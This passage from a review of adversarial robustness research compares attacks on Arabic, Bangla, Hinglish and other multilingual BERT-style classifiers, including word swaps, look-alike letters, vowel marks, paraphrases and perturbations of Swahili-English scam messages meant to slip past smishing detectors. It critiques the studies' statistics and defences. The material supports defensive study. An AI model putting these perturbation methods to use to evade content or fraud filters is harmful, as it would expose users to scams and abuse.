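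Alajmi and colleagues, however, used a setting that they describe as hiding one token at a time while keeping the rest of the sentence. If that description is accurate, their scores are close to TextFooler's deletion scores and would also miss the redundant words. They then sorted the words by the size of the score, ignoring its sign. This could be a problem because a word with a large score may be pushing the model towards the wrong label, and replacing it could make the model more confident in the right one.

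The first word-level attack replaces the highest-scoring words with suggestions from AraBERT's masked language model. The second replaces conjunctions with others of similar meaning, starting with the highest-scoring. Farasa's splitting helps with the second attack because the most common Arabic conjunction, و ("and"), is normally attached to another word.

### Opposite rankings from the two word-level attacks

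The success rates below are the accuracy drops divided by clean accuracy.

| Victim model | Clean accuracy | After masked-model attack | Drop in points | Success rate | After conjunction attack | Drop in points | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 81% | 13 | 13.8% | 36% | 58 | 61.7% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 60% | 39 | 39.4% | 97.5% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 70.7% | 24.3 | 25.6% | 73.5% | 21.5 | 22.6% |
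| mBERT | 87% | 47.8% | 39.2 | 45.1% | 83% | 4 | 4.6% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 50% | 44 | 46.8% | 55% | 39 | 41.5% |

AraBERT was the hardest model to fool with masked-model replacements and the easiest to fool with new conjunctions. MARBERT was almost unaffected by the conjunction attack but lost 39 points under masked-model replacement. The two attacks therefore rank these models in opposite orders, which a study using only one of them would miss.

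Alajmi and colleagues conclude that AraBERT is less vulnerable to replacement with similar words, but AraBERT also supplied the replacements. It would tend to propose words that it treats as interchangeable with the original, and the classifier fine-tuned from AraBERT started with much the same parameters. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspected a similar effect when BAE did badly against BERT. The overlap can't protect a classifier completely, since Alshahrani and colleagues used AraBERT's suggestions to change half of its labels on hotel reviews. Repeating the attack with words proposed by MARBERT would show how much of AraBERT's 13.8% comes from the overlap.

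The conjunction results are also puzzling. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that AraBERT and XLM-T depend more on the sentence structure that conjunctions express. Yet conjunctions usually reveal little about whether a tweet is positive, and replacing them hardly affected mBERT and MARBERT. The printed example replaces a relative pronoun, not a conjunction, changing من ("who") to اللذي, which seems to be a misspelling of الذي ("who"). If the attack often introduced misspellings, some of its success would come from unfamiliar strings, not from changes in grammar.

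### Similarity scores that don't agree

Alajmi and colleagues write that their attacks produced grammatically correct texts with similar meanings. They report no grammar check or human ratings, so the claim depends on the automatic scores.

For the masked-model attack, those scores suggest the opposite. The perturbation rate, measured by edit distance, was 64% for CaMeLBERT, 69% for mBERT and around 80% for MARBERT and XLM-T. Average cosine similarity was only 25% to 38% across the victim models. The paraphrase attack, which rewrites the entire text, had a perturbation rate of 83% and a cosine similarity of 39%. By these measures, the masked-model attack, which replaces words, changed the tweets about as much as the paraphrase attack did.

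The printed example is far milder. In الصديق هو من يواسيك وقت الضيق ("A friend is the one who comforts you in hard times"), the attack replaces الصديق ("friend") with الرفيق ("companion") and الضيق ("distress") with الشدة ("hardship"). This is five character edits in a text of 29 characters, or 17%. A typical altered tweet must have changed much more, so the 39-to-44-point drops for three of the models don't show that a few near-synonyms can fool them. Alshahrani and colleagues' threshold of 0.80 would have rejected a text with average similarity, although the two studies may have used different encoders.

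The conjunction attack has the reverse problem. Its cosine similarity was between 93% and 96%, but its angular similarity, which Alajmi and colleagues label "USE Similarity", was only 50% to 52%. Under their formula, an average cosine of 96% implies an angular similarity of at least 91%, while the reported 51% would mean that the texts were almost unrelated. For the masked-model and paraphrase attacks, the two measures roughly agree with the formula, so the error seems to affect particular attacks, including the one that adds vowel marks. For that attack on mBERT, the reported cosine is 90% and the reported angular similarity is 68%, but the formula gives about 86%.

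The disagreement between the two columns also appears in the paper's conclusions. The abstract describes conjunction changes as preserving high similarity, which fits one column, while the final section identifies them as the cause of the largest fall in similarity, which fits the other. Changing a conjunction probably does preserve most of a tweet's meaning, but only human ratings could confirm that here.

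### Vowel marks and paraphrases

Adding vowel marks separated the models far more than paraphrasing did.

| Victim model | Accuracy after vowel marks | Success rate | Accuracy after paraphrase | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 2% | 97.9% | 14% | 85.1% |
| MARBERT | 94% | 5.1% | 14% | 85.9% |
| CaMeLBERT | 15% | 84.2% | 22% | 76.8% |
| mBERT | 45% | 48.3% | 28% | 67.8% |
| XLM-T | 65% | 30.9% | 11% | 88.3% |

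The tweets originally contained no vowel marks, so the models were fine-tuned without them. Swapping letters for look-alikes gave the same ranking, with AraBERT falling to 0% and MARBERT only to 86%. Alajmi and colleagues attribute MARBERT's resistance to look-alikes to the noisy, mixed text in its pretraining data. XLM-T, which was also pretrained on tweets, came second against both attacks. CaMeLBERT did badly despite its dialect data, so pretraining on tweets may matter more here than pretraining on dialects. However, an attack using spellings that imitated dialect pronunciation lowered AraBERT's accuracy by only 3 points.

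The paraphrase results look too strong. With two balanced labels, guessing would give about 50% accuracy, but the five classifiers scored 11% to 28%. Attacks tailored to a model can push its accuracy below 50%, but these classifiers were all tested on the same set of paraphrases, produced by AraT5, a model for summarising Arabic. Alajmi and colleagues may have kept mainly paraphrases that changed predictions, or many paraphrases may have reversed the sentiment or carried the wrong label. The 76-point average drop is therefore weak evidence that faithfully rephrasing a tweet would fool these models.

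### Adversarial training

Alshahrani and colleagues added the texts that had fooled AraBERT to its training data, fine-tuned it again and repeated the attack. AraBERT's mean score under attack, which isn't a measure of accuracy, rose slightly, from 73.90 to 76.51 on hotel reviews and from 63.62 to 65.69 on posts.

Alajmi and colleagues report much larger ones. The table gives accuracy under attack before and after adversarial training, in percent.

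| Victim model | Masked-model words | Conjunctions | Vowel marks | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 81 → 87.2 | 36 → 49.3 | 2 → 22.6 | 14 → 52.3 |
| MARBERT | 60 → 83.9 | 97.5 → 98.9 | 94 → 95.7 | 14 → 62.4 |
| CaMeLBERT | 70.7 → 86.5 | 73.5 → 81.3 | 15 → 30.4 | 22 → 67.3 |
| mBERT | 47.8 → 71.1 | 83 → 85.8 | 45 → 55.7 | 28 → 60.6 |
| XLM-T | 50 → 78.3 | 55 → 76.4 | 65 → 73.0 | 11 → 48.4 |

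Clean accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points, and training took 25% to 40% longer. The largest gains were on paraphrases, but AraBERT and XLM-T still did only about as well as guessing on them. Alajmi and colleagues write that AraBERT improved the most in relative terms, which is true mainly because it started at 0% on look-alike letters and 2% on vowel marks. Averaged over all six attacks, CaMeLBERT gained more percentage points (19.2 compared with 16.9).

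Alajmi and colleagues don't say whether they ran the attacks again on the retrained models, so it is unclear how much the gains on replaced words show. A model that resists texts designed to fool its earlier version may still fail when the attack searches for new ones. MARBERT's 98.9% accuracy on altered conjunctions gives reason to doubt that the attacks were rerun, because it is higher than the 97% to 98% accuracy the model should have had on clean text after retraining.

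Some of the test sets were probably small. All ten post-training accuracies on vowel marks and look-alike letters are whole multiples of 1/115, which suggests 115 texts. MARBERT's gain on vowel marks would then be about two tweets. AraBERT improved by too much for chance to explain, but it still misclassified more than three quarters of the marked tweets. Deleting all vowel marks before classification would be a much better defence against this attack, because the original tweets had none and deletion would restore them exactly, without retraining.

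## Bangla and mixed Hindi-English text

Bangla (also called Bengali) and Hindi have their own scripts, but people online often type them in Latin letters and mix them with English. The studies below cover both kinds of text.

### One word, several spellings

Hindi and Bangla have no standard spelling in Latin letters, so people write words roughly as they sound. *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* (Mamta, Ahmad and Ekbal, 2023) gives the example of हाँ ("yes"), which can be written *haan*, *haa* or *ha*. The spelling depends partly on the writer's dialect, accent and region. People also vary the spelling of English words in mixed-language posts, writing *nyc* for "nice" and *W8* for "wait".

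A reader can sound out an unfamiliar spelling of a word, but a tokeniser may split each spelling into different pieces, so the model has to learn each one separately. Mixed text also makes word replacement harder, because the attack program needs synonyms in two languages and has to identify which language a word belongs to. For example, *main* can be the Hindi word for "I" or an English adjective.

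### Five attacks on five models in Bangla

In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attacked five models used to classify sentiment in Bangla: BanglaBERT, its variant for mixed text BanglishBERT, XLM-R, and two multilingual models for Indian languages, MuRIL and IndicBERTv2. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets with positive, neutral and negative labels.

| Dataset | Source | Texts | Most common label |
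|---|---|---|---|
| youtube_sentiment | YouTube comments | 1,957 | negative, 44% |
| BASA_Cricket | social media and newspapers | 2,085 | negative, 73% |
| CogniSenti | social media | 4,599 | neutral, 57% |
| blp23 | social media | 35,266 | negative, 45% |

TextFooler and BAE served as baselines for three attacks of their own:

- The paraphrase attack rewrites the whole text with BanglaT5, a Bangla text generator.
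- The back-translation attack translates the text into English and back into Bangla.
- The word-swap attack ranks words by deleting them, masks an important one and lets XLM-R fill the gap.

An altered text must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, measured with the LaBSE sentence encoder. The word-swap attack can change at most 20% of the tokens. Ahmed and colleagues write that TextFooler and BAE ran under an identical protocol, but they don't say whether the 20% cap applied to those two attacks or where TextFooler's Bangla synonyms came from.

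The main results are attack success rates in percent, averaged over the four datasets.

| Victim model | BAE | TextFooler | Back-translation | Paraphrase | Word swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL | 40.2 | 20.6 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| XLM-R | 50.5 | 29.9 | 23.1 | 15.5 | 1.0 |
| IndicBERTv2 | 57.7 | 33.0 | 21.9 | 16.7 | 0.2 |
| BanglaBERT | 58.6 | 37.4 | 23.4 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| BanglishBERT | 64.2 | 39.6 | 26.3 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
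| Average | 54.2 | 32.1 | 21.5 | 15.3 | 0.2 |

All of these classifiers had already had adversarial training. The abstract gives BAE's 54.2% success rate without mentioning this, though the results section explains it. BAE's rate on ordinary fine-tuned classifiers could be quite different.

BAE was the strongest attack by a wide margin, but nobody rated the altered texts. In English, readers often found that BAE's altered texts had lost their original sentiment, even though the attack filtered out known antonyms. *destroR* mentions no such filter for Bangla, so some of the 54.2% may come from replacements that reversed the sentiment. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that LaBSE can overestimate similarity for very short texts and that they still need human ratings.

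### Why the word-swap attack stopped working

BAE and the word-swap attack both hide a word and use a masked language model to replace it, but BAE succeeded on 54.2% of texts and the word-swap attack on 0.2%. The word-swap pseudocode replaces only one word in each altered text, while BAE keeps its best replacement and moves on to the next word. The 20% cap on changed words also prevents any change to comments of fewer than five words.

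In an earlier case study, Ahmed and colleagues attacked a BanglaBERT classifier that had not been adversarially trained. Word swaps succeeded most often, in 25.6% of 160 cases on YouTube comments and 30.5% of 190 cases on blp23. The program saves up to ten altered versions of each text, and both counts are multiples of ten, so the cases may come from only 16 and 19 texts. The pseudocode contains no similarity check, so the case study may have accepted replacements that the main experiment would have rejected.

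Some of the printed examples change the meaning. One word swap turned a comment about young Bangladeshis studying abroad into one about studying "here", though the predicted label stayed the same. Back-translation changed a comment meaning "In a word, extraordinary" to "It's unbelievable", and the prediction went from positive to neutral. Ahmed and colleagues say this preserves the meaning, but "unbelievable" can express either praise or disbelief.

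In another example, the paraphrase attack rewrote the romanised word *pagol* ("mad") in Bangla script, as পাগল, and added a word meaning "a person". The prediction changed from negative to neutral according to the table of examples, but to positive according to the text.

### What adversarial training achieved

The adversarial-training results show how the success rates, averaged over the five models, depended on which adversarial examples went into the training data.

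| Examples added to training | Paraphrase | Back-translation | Word swap | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 16.4 | 22.9 | 0.2 | 33.5 | 56.2 |
| Back-translations | 15.4 | 20.9 | 0.4 | 32.0 | 54.8 |
| All attacks | 14.1 | 20.7 | 0.2 | 30.9 | 51.7 |

Training on all the attacks gave the lowest attack success rate in every column, though it tied with training on paraphrases for word swaps. The differences are small, at most 4.5 points, and each result comes from a single training run. Surprisingly, training on back-translations protected the models against paraphrases slightly better than training on paraphrases did.

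Ahmed and colleagues conclude that adversarial training recovers robustness, and that training on one attack protects against others. Neither claim follows from these results, because the table has no row for models without adversarial training. They say the comparison with those models is still in progress.

The only figures for an undefended model come from the case study, where attacks succeeded less often than they did against the BanglaBERT models with adversarial training. Paraphrases succeeded on about 13% of texts against the undefended BanglaBERT and 16.3% against the adversarially trained models. Back-translation succeeded on 14% to 18% of texts against the undefended model and 23.4% against the trained ones. The case study used different test texts and a separately trained classifier, so this doesn't show that adversarial training made the models more vulnerable.

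### Is MuRIL more robust than the Bangla models?

Every attack had its lowest success rate against MuRIL, except word swaps, where MuRIL tied with BanglaBERT and BanglishBERT at 0.0%. Under BAE, the rate for MuRIL was more than 10 percentage points below that of the next-best model. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that pretraining on Bangla doesn't make a model robust, and describe the two Bangla models as the easiest to fool. That description fits BanglishBERT under the four attacks that had much effect, but paraphrases fooled IndicBERTv2 slightly more often than BanglaBERT.

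The paper doesn't give clean accuracy for each model, so we can't rule out that MuRIL was simply a worse classifier. A model that labelled every text in BASA_Cricket negative would be right 73% of the time, and no attack could change its predictions, so its attack success rate would be 0%. A model heavily biased towards the most common label would get part of the same advantage. Clean accuracy and the score for each label would show whether this happened.

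BanglaBERT and BanglishBERT also differ from MuRIL in how they were pretrained. They use ELECTRA, in which a small masked language model replaces some words in a text and the main network learns to spot the replacements. BAE's replacements also come from a masked language model, so this pretraining might make a classifier unusually sensitive to them. MuRIL's lead could therefore come from the pretraining method rather than the choice of languages.

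Every attack succeeded more often against XLM-R than against MuRIL. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that MuRIL's broad subword vocabulary makes it less dependent on individual tokens, but XLM-R's vocabulary is even larger.

The ranking may not hold on every dataset either, because the published rates are averages over all four. Ahmed and colleagues promise to release their models, code and a record of each attacked text, which should let readers calculate results for each dataset.

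### Letters and synonyms in twelve Indian languages

*Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested encoder classifiers that had not been adversarially trained in twelve Indian languages, including Bangla and Hindi. Most of the attacks change one letter in each targeted word. In the Hindi sentence for "This is the worst book ever", changing बेकार (*bekaar*, "useless") to वेकार (*vekaar*) turned a 99% confident negative prediction into a positive one.

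The table shows the effect of replacing Bangla letters with similar-sounding ones. The inference task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, and the attack altered the first. The success rates are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Victim model | Sentiment: accuracy before → after (%) | Success (%) | Inference: accuracy before → after (%) | Success (%) |
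|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERTv2 | 95.5 → 25.6 | 73.2 | 71.1 → 24.8 | 65.1 |
| MuRIL | 89.1 → 19.3 | 78.3 | 74.9 → 27.4 | 63.4 |
| XLM-R base | 86.3 → 23.0 | 73.3 | 70.6 → 23.5 | 66.7 |
| XLM-R large | 94.3 → 28.7 | 69.6 | 75.4 → 27.8 | 63.1 |
| mBERT | 63.9 → 12.8 | 80.0 | 59.7 → 16.8 | 71.9 |

When letters were changed, MuRIL was easier to fool on sentiment than IndicBERTv2 and both versions of XLM-R, but on inference it did slightly better than all but the large XLM-R. These results don't contradict MuRIL's lead in *destroR*, which was under word replacement, but they show that its advantage isn't general.

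Ghosh and colleagues also swapped letters for similar-looking ones. Under this attack, MuRIL's accuracy on Bangla sentiment was 21.4%, compared with 43.7% for IndicBERTv2. The comparison isn't fair, because the attack had an average of 2.3 candidate replacements per word against MuRIL and only 1.2 against IndicBERTv2. The same imbalance affects mBERT and XLM-R.

They conclude that larger models are more robust. Averaged over the twelve languages on sentiment, attacks using similar-sounding letters succeeded on 70.9% of texts against the base XLM-R and 67.7% against the large one. Attacks using random letters succeeded slightly more often against the large model (79.8% compared with 78.4%), but its accuracy under attack was still 0.7 points higher because its clean accuracy was higher.

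A separate word-level attack on IndicBERTv2 took synonyms from IndoWordNet, a set of linked wordnets for Indian languages. The attack's success varied widely between languages on the same sentiment benchmark.

| Language | Candidates per word | Accuracy before → after (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 1.1 | 94.8 → 79.1 | 16.6 |
| Telugu | 1.6 | 94.8 → 67.3 | 29.0 |
| Bangla | 2.1 | 95.5 → 51.3 | 46.3 |
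| Gujarati | 6.0 | 94.3 → 26.9 | 71.5 |
| Hindi | 10.8 | 95.7 → 16.0 | 83.3 |

The synonym-replacement attack had far fewer synonyms to try in the Dravidian languages, which include Tamil and Telugu. This weakens Ghosh and colleagues' claim that those languages are the most robust to the attack. The classifier probably isn't five times as easy to fool in Hindi as in Tamil. A fairer test would give the attack the same number of synonyms to try in each language.

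Three native speakers of each language checked 50 texts altered by the synonym attack. They gave the correct label to 88% of the Hindi texts and 82% of the Bangla ones, compared with 100% and 92% of the originals. Average grammar scores fell from 4.57 to 4.04 in Hindi and from 4.11 to 3.65 in Bangla. For the attack that uses similar-sounding letters, the raters listened to recordings instead of reading the texts, so their answers don't show how noticeable the misspellings are in writing.

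### Respelled words in Hinglish, 2023

An older study by Mamta and colleagues tested an attack on Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English in Latin letters. The attack finds the important words by leaving each one out in turn, then replaces groups of one to three letters in those words with others that sound similar. It might change *movie* to *moovee*, for example, but it never substitutes a different word.

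The victim models labelled Facebook posts as positive, neutral or negative. The success rates again follow from the accuracies.

| Victim model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 67.87% | 37.93% | 44.1% |
| English RoBERTa | 64.90% | 38.32% | 41.0% |
| mBERT | 65.31% | 42.78% | 34.5% |
| IndicBERT | 55.02% | 35.18% | 36.1% |

Mamta and colleagues give mBERT's relative accuracy loss as 52.66%, apparently because they divided the drop in accuracy by accuracy under attack instead of clean accuracy. They also give IndicBERT's clean accuracy as 49% in the text but 55.02% in the tables.

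The attack respelled 47% of the words in each post for BERT and 45% for RoBERTa, so the results apply to heavily altered posts. The paper reports no human ratings of these posts, and some changes go beyond ordinary spelling variation. For example, changing *mai* ("I") to *mee* also changes the vowel sound.

As a defence, they gave the models each word's Soundex code along with its spelling. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so *acha* and *achha* ("okay") both become A200. Before fine-tuning, they trained the models further on about 33,000 Hinglish sentences with the codes placed between the words. The table compares BERT's results after this extra training with its results after the same training without the codes.

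| Version of BERT | Clean accuracy | Texts altered to fool the original BERT | Attack rerun on this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.87% | 37.93% | 37.93% |
| Extra training on Hinglish | 68.64% | 57.54% | 41.16% |
| Extra training with Soundex codes | 70.36% | 63.01% | 62.50% |

Extra training on Hinglish seemed to improve robustness a lot, but most of the gain disappeared when the attack was rerun. The version with Soundex codes kept almost all of its gain. The Arabic study by Alajmi and colleagues may have missed a similar loss.

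The defence suits this attack because a similar-sounding respelling often has the same Soundex code as the original. It would do little against synonyms, which normally have different codes, and it misses some natural variation. Under the standard rules, *haan* becomes H500 while *haa* and *ha* become H000, so the three spellings of "yes" still don't all match. Soundex also ignores digits, so *W8* gets a different code from "wait".

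Mamta and colleagues ran the same attack on mixed Punjabi-English text, where BERT's accuracy fell from 71.14% to 26.40%, or to 54.88% with the Soundex defence. They didn't attack their mixed Bangla-English dataset because it contains words in Bangla script, for which they had no list of similar-sounding letter groups.

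## Comparing models by pretraining language and size

A developer who needs a Ukrainian, Arabic or Bangla classifier can usually choose between a monolingual and a multilingual encoder, and many encoders come in base and large sizes. The best evidence on which choices are more robust comes from studies that attack several models in the same language. Comparing a Polish model with an Arabic one wouldn't show this, because the texts, synonyms and attack program also change.

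### Monolingual against multilingual models

The table compares pairs of models tested with the same attack on the same dataset. Each figure is the attack success rate against the monolingual model minus the rate against the multilingual one, in percentage points. A positive figure means the multilingual model was more robust.

| Texts | Monolingual | Multilingual | Synonyms or conjunctions | Words from a masked language model |
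|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian reviews | Ukr-RoBERTa | XLM-R | +16.6 | +3.3 |
| Ukrainian headlines | Ukr-RoBERTa | XLM-R | +6.1 | −6.0 |
| Ukrainian Telegram posts | Ukr-RoBERTa | XLM-R | +0.6 | +5.1 |
| Arabic tweets | AraBERT | mBERT | +57.1 | −31.2 |
| Arabic tweets | MARBERT | XLM-T | −40.0 | −7.4 |
| Bangla, four datasets | BanglaBERT | XLM-R | +7.5 | +8.1 |
| Bangla, four datasets | BanglaBERT | MuRIL | +16.8 | +18.4 |

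The Ukrainian figures are derived from the accuracies Mudryi and Ignatenko report for TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and the Arabic figures from Alajmi and colleagues' results for their conjunction and masked-model attacks. The Bangla figures come from Ahmed and colleagues, who used TextFooler and BAE on adversarially trained classifiers.

The multilingual model was more robust in ten of the fourteen comparisons, but many of these share a model or a dataset, so the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. Which model is more robust also depends on the attack. On Ukrainian headlines, XLM-R did better than Ukr-RoBERTa under TextFooler and worse under BERT-Attack. The paper gives two clean accuracies for Ukr-RoBERTa on headlines, but the ranking under each attack is the same with either. In Arabic, mBERT beat AraBERT by 57 points under one attack and lost to it by 31 under the other.

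The Bangla results are more consistent. Ahmed and colleagues describe the ranking of their five models as stable across attacks, but the models ranked between MuRIL and BanglishBERT change order. For example, XLM-R comes second under BAE, TextFooler and paraphrasing, but third under back-translation.

Monolingual models also differ greatly in robustness. The conjunction attack's success rate was 60 points higher against AraBERT than against MARBERT, although both are Arabic models. That gap is wider than any in the table, so it is hard to predict how robust a model will be from the fact that it is monolingual.

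### How much could be chance

An attack on a limited number of texts gives only an estimate of the success rate. If the attack succeeds on a share *p* of *n* correctly classified texts, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a success rate of 50% on 500 texts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 500) = 0.044, or ±4.4 points. The margin for the difference between two such rates is wider, about ±6.2 points, if the two models were tested on separate samples.

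By this measure, the differences between the two models on the Ukrainian Telegram posts could be due to chance. Each classifier got a little over 300 posts right, so the margin is about 8 points for TextFooler and 7 for BERT-Attack, while the differences are 0.6 and 5.1 points. The review test set has 1,500 texts. If the attacks ran on all of them, the margins are about 4.0 and 2.9 points, so the 16.6-point difference is too large to be chance and the 3.3-point difference barely exceeds its margin.

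These margins account only for the choice of test texts, not for random variation between fine-tuning runs or bias from an attack that suits one model better than another.

### Domain, training recipe and related candidates

Pairing the Arabic models by pretraining domain makes the results easier to understand. MARBERT and XLM-T were both pretrained on many tweets, and MARBERT was more robust under both word-level attacks. It was also more robust when the attack added vowel marks (by 25.8 points) or paraphrased the tweets (by 2.4 points). AraBERT and mBERT were pretrained mostly on edited text such as news and Wikipedia. AraBERT did worse than mBERT under the attacks that used conjunctions, vowel marks and paraphrases, and better only under the masked-model attack.

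A monolingual model may therefore have an advantage when both models have been trained on the kind of text they will classify. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, and MARBERT's clean accuracy of 99% looks too high for tweets.

Another possible explanation for AraBERT's one win is that AraBERT also proposed the replacement words. If a victim model is more robust to words proposed by the same or a related model, the Ukrainian study should show this effect too, because large XLM-R proposed BERT-Attack's candidates and base XLM-R was one of the victims. Base XLM-R's lead over Ukr-RoBERTa should then have grown when the attack changed from TextFooler to BERT-Attack. It grew on Telegram posts but shrank on reviews and disappeared on headlines.

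XLM-R also supplied the replacement words in the Bangla word-swap attack, which fooled XLM-R slightly more often than the other models. This is the opposite of the apparent protective effect in Arabic, although the rates are too low to mean much. The Arabic effect could still be real, because AraBERT generated the attack on a classifier that started from AraBERT's own parameters, whereas the base and large versions of XLM-R share only their vocabulary and pretraining text. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using BanglaBERT or MuRIL to propose words in future, but both are also among the models attacked in their study, so they would need to try several sources of candidate words to rule out a bias.

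The training recipe also matters. Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on the same English texts, so neither language nor size explains the differences between them. Averaged over two attacks, the success rate on political bias was 47.0% against BERT and 34.8% against RoBERTa. On gender bias, the rate was slightly higher against RoBERTa (46.5%) than against BERT (43.6%). The 12-point difference on political bias is larger than most of the Ukrainian and Bangla differences in the table. BanglaBERT and XLM-R also differ in training recipe, since BanglaBERT uses ELECTRA.

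A weak classifier can look robust. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report that TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an English BERT from 48% to 3%, while attacks on RoBERTa had a success rate of 0%, which they call remarkable resilience. But in Turbal and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler succeeded on 45% to 68% of texts against a RoBERTa of the same size. A classifier that gives every text the same label would also produce a rate of 0%. BERT's accuracy of only 48% before the attack is another sign that fine-tuning may not have worked properly, unless the task has many labels.

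### mBERT and XLM-R in thirteen more languages

mBERT and XLM-R both cover about a hundred languages, so the number of languages can't explain a difference in robustness between them. They still differ in pretraining text, vocabulary and training procedure.

In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024) fine-tuned the base versions of both models on thirteen languages, including Persian, Catalan, Malay and Welsh. One task was to pick the title of a Wikipedia article section from four candidates. They paired each language with a larger one, such as Catalan with Spanish. In the Catalan test texts, they then replaced the words that also occur in the Spanish training data with similar words found only in Catalan. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven languages and the average over all thirteen.

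| Language | mBERT before → after | Drop | XLM-R before → after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 81.6 → 79.1 | 2.5 | 81.0 → 76.5 | 4.5 |
| Catalan | 85.9 → 83.0 | 2.9 | 83.9 → 78.0 | 5.9 |
| Slovak | 83.5 → 78.5 | 5.0 | 82.3 → 75.1 | 7.2 |
| Malay | 82.7 → 71.8 | 10.9 | 80.3 → 62.4 | 17.9 |
| Hindi | 73.8 → 72.5 | 1.3 | 77.8 → 77.1 | 0.7 |
| Breton | 71.1 → 66.1 | 5.0 | 59.3 → 55.2 | 4.1 |
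| Sicilian | 64.3 → 57.1 | 7.2 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 1.0 |
| All thirteen | 79.8 → 74.4 | 5.4 | 72.7 → 65.1 | 7.6 |

XLM-R lost more accuracy than mBERT in ten of the thirteen languages. Manafi and Krishnaswamy averaged three runs and used paired t-tests to compare each model's scores before and after the change, but not to compare the two models with each other. Applying the same test to the difference between the models gives an average of 2.2 points in mBERT's favour, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.3. This is weak evidence that mBERT was more robust on this task. When the task was to find names of people, places and organisations, replacing the surrounding words lowered both models' scores by about the same amount (7.1 points for mBERT and 6.7 for XLM-R).

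A small drop in accuracy can be misleading. XLM-R, which unlike mBERT was not pretrained on Sicilian, lost just one point when words in Sicilian text were changed, because its accuracy was already low. It scored only 40.0% before the changes, and guessing among the four titles gives 25%.

The program replaces words without querying the classifier, so the test is not a search for adversarial examples. It picks the most similar word using each model's own vectors, so the two models saw different texts. In the English examples, "hijackers" becomes "triumphs" with mBERT's vectors and "males" with XLM-R's. A Persian speaker who checked the replacements found that many rhymed with the original or shared a word piece with it, such as *sard* and *sardard* ("headache"). In Breton, random replacements caused a similar drop. The results therefore measure how much a model depends on particular words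 more than how it handles synonyms.

The Persian examples show that a vocabulary can affect both the attack and the victim model. If two words have similar vectors because they share a subword, an attack that uses those vectors to choose replacements will propose poor ones. None of these studies changed only the vocabulary while keeping the pretraining text fixed, so their results don't isolate the tokeniser's effect.

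### Scam messages in English and Swahili

A more recent comparison of mBERT and XLM-R concerns smishing, or phishing by text message. Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, fine-tuned both models on 27,037 English and Swahili messages, of which only 356 were malicious. They ranked each message's tokens by the attention they received in the last layer, which requires white-box access. Gemini, a generative model, then altered the top three, six or ten tokens in one of three ways:

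- It replaced characters with lookalikes, inserted invisible characters or misspelled the word.
- It added or removed spaces, or moved punctuation.
- It translated the key phrases from English to Swahili or the other way round.

The score is F1, which combines the share of malicious messages the model detects with the share of the messages it flags that are malicious. The table shows each model's loss in F1 as a percentage of its F1 on unaltered messages.

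| Attack | Tokens targeted | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Characters | 6 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Characters | 10 | 15.2 | 23.3 |
| Spacing | 3 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Spacing | 6 | 18.6 | 9.6 |
| Spacing | 10 | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| Translation | 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Translation | 6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Translation | 10 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Chiuseni and colleagues conclude that XLM-R is less resilient than mBERT despite its higher clean score, but this depends on how many tokens the attack targets. Their conclusion holds at ten tokens. With three tokens, XLM-R lost less than mBERT under every attack, and with six it lost less under two of the three.

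They suggest that XLM-R concentrates its attention on fewer tokens, which makes those tokens easier to exploit, but they didn't measure this. XLM-R's tokenizer may also contribute. It has a larger vocabulary and tends to split words into fewer pieces, so ten of its tokens can cover more of a message than ten of mBERT's.

The test set contains only about 71 malicious messages. If the F1 scores refer to the malicious class, XLM-R's clean score of 0.9565 and mBERT's of 0.9429 are consistent with each model finding 66 of the 71, with one false alarm for XLM-R and three for mBERT. XLM-R's advantage on clean data would then be only two fewer false alarms. Under the strongest character attack, assuming the number of false alarms stayed the same, mBERT would have found about 49 malicious messages and XLM-R about 42. That is a difference of 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16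 points if the two samples are treated as independent. The paper's significance test doesn't settle whether mBERT and XLM-R differ, because it compares both with three older types of classifier.

Translation had the smallest effect at the highest strength, probably because of the models' multilingual pretraining. The models give a scam phrase in Swahili a vector close to that of its English equivalent, so translating the phrase does little to hide it.

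### Base against large encoders

There is little direct evidence on how model size affects robustness outside English. Only two of the studies described earlier compare a base encoder with a large one, and they altered letters or syllables, not whole words.

In Tibetan, the large CINO lost less accuracy than the base version on news but more on sentiment, and the two scored almost the same on the human-approved AdvTS texts. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests on twelve Indian languages, the large XLM-R was slightly harder to fool than the base version with similar-sounding letters and slightly easier with random ones. Any benefit from size in these experiments is a few points and depends on the attack.

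English results are only indirect evidence, since the pretraining text, vocabulary and synonyms differ. Turbal and colleagues attacked base and large encoders with TextFooler and with A2T, which ranks words by gradient and takes synonyms from counter-fitted vectors. The table gives the two attacks' average success rate in percent. The models learned each task from 600 labelled texts, with or without the extra round of training on 12,000 texts described earlier.

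| Model and task | 600 texts: base | Large | With extra round: base | Large |
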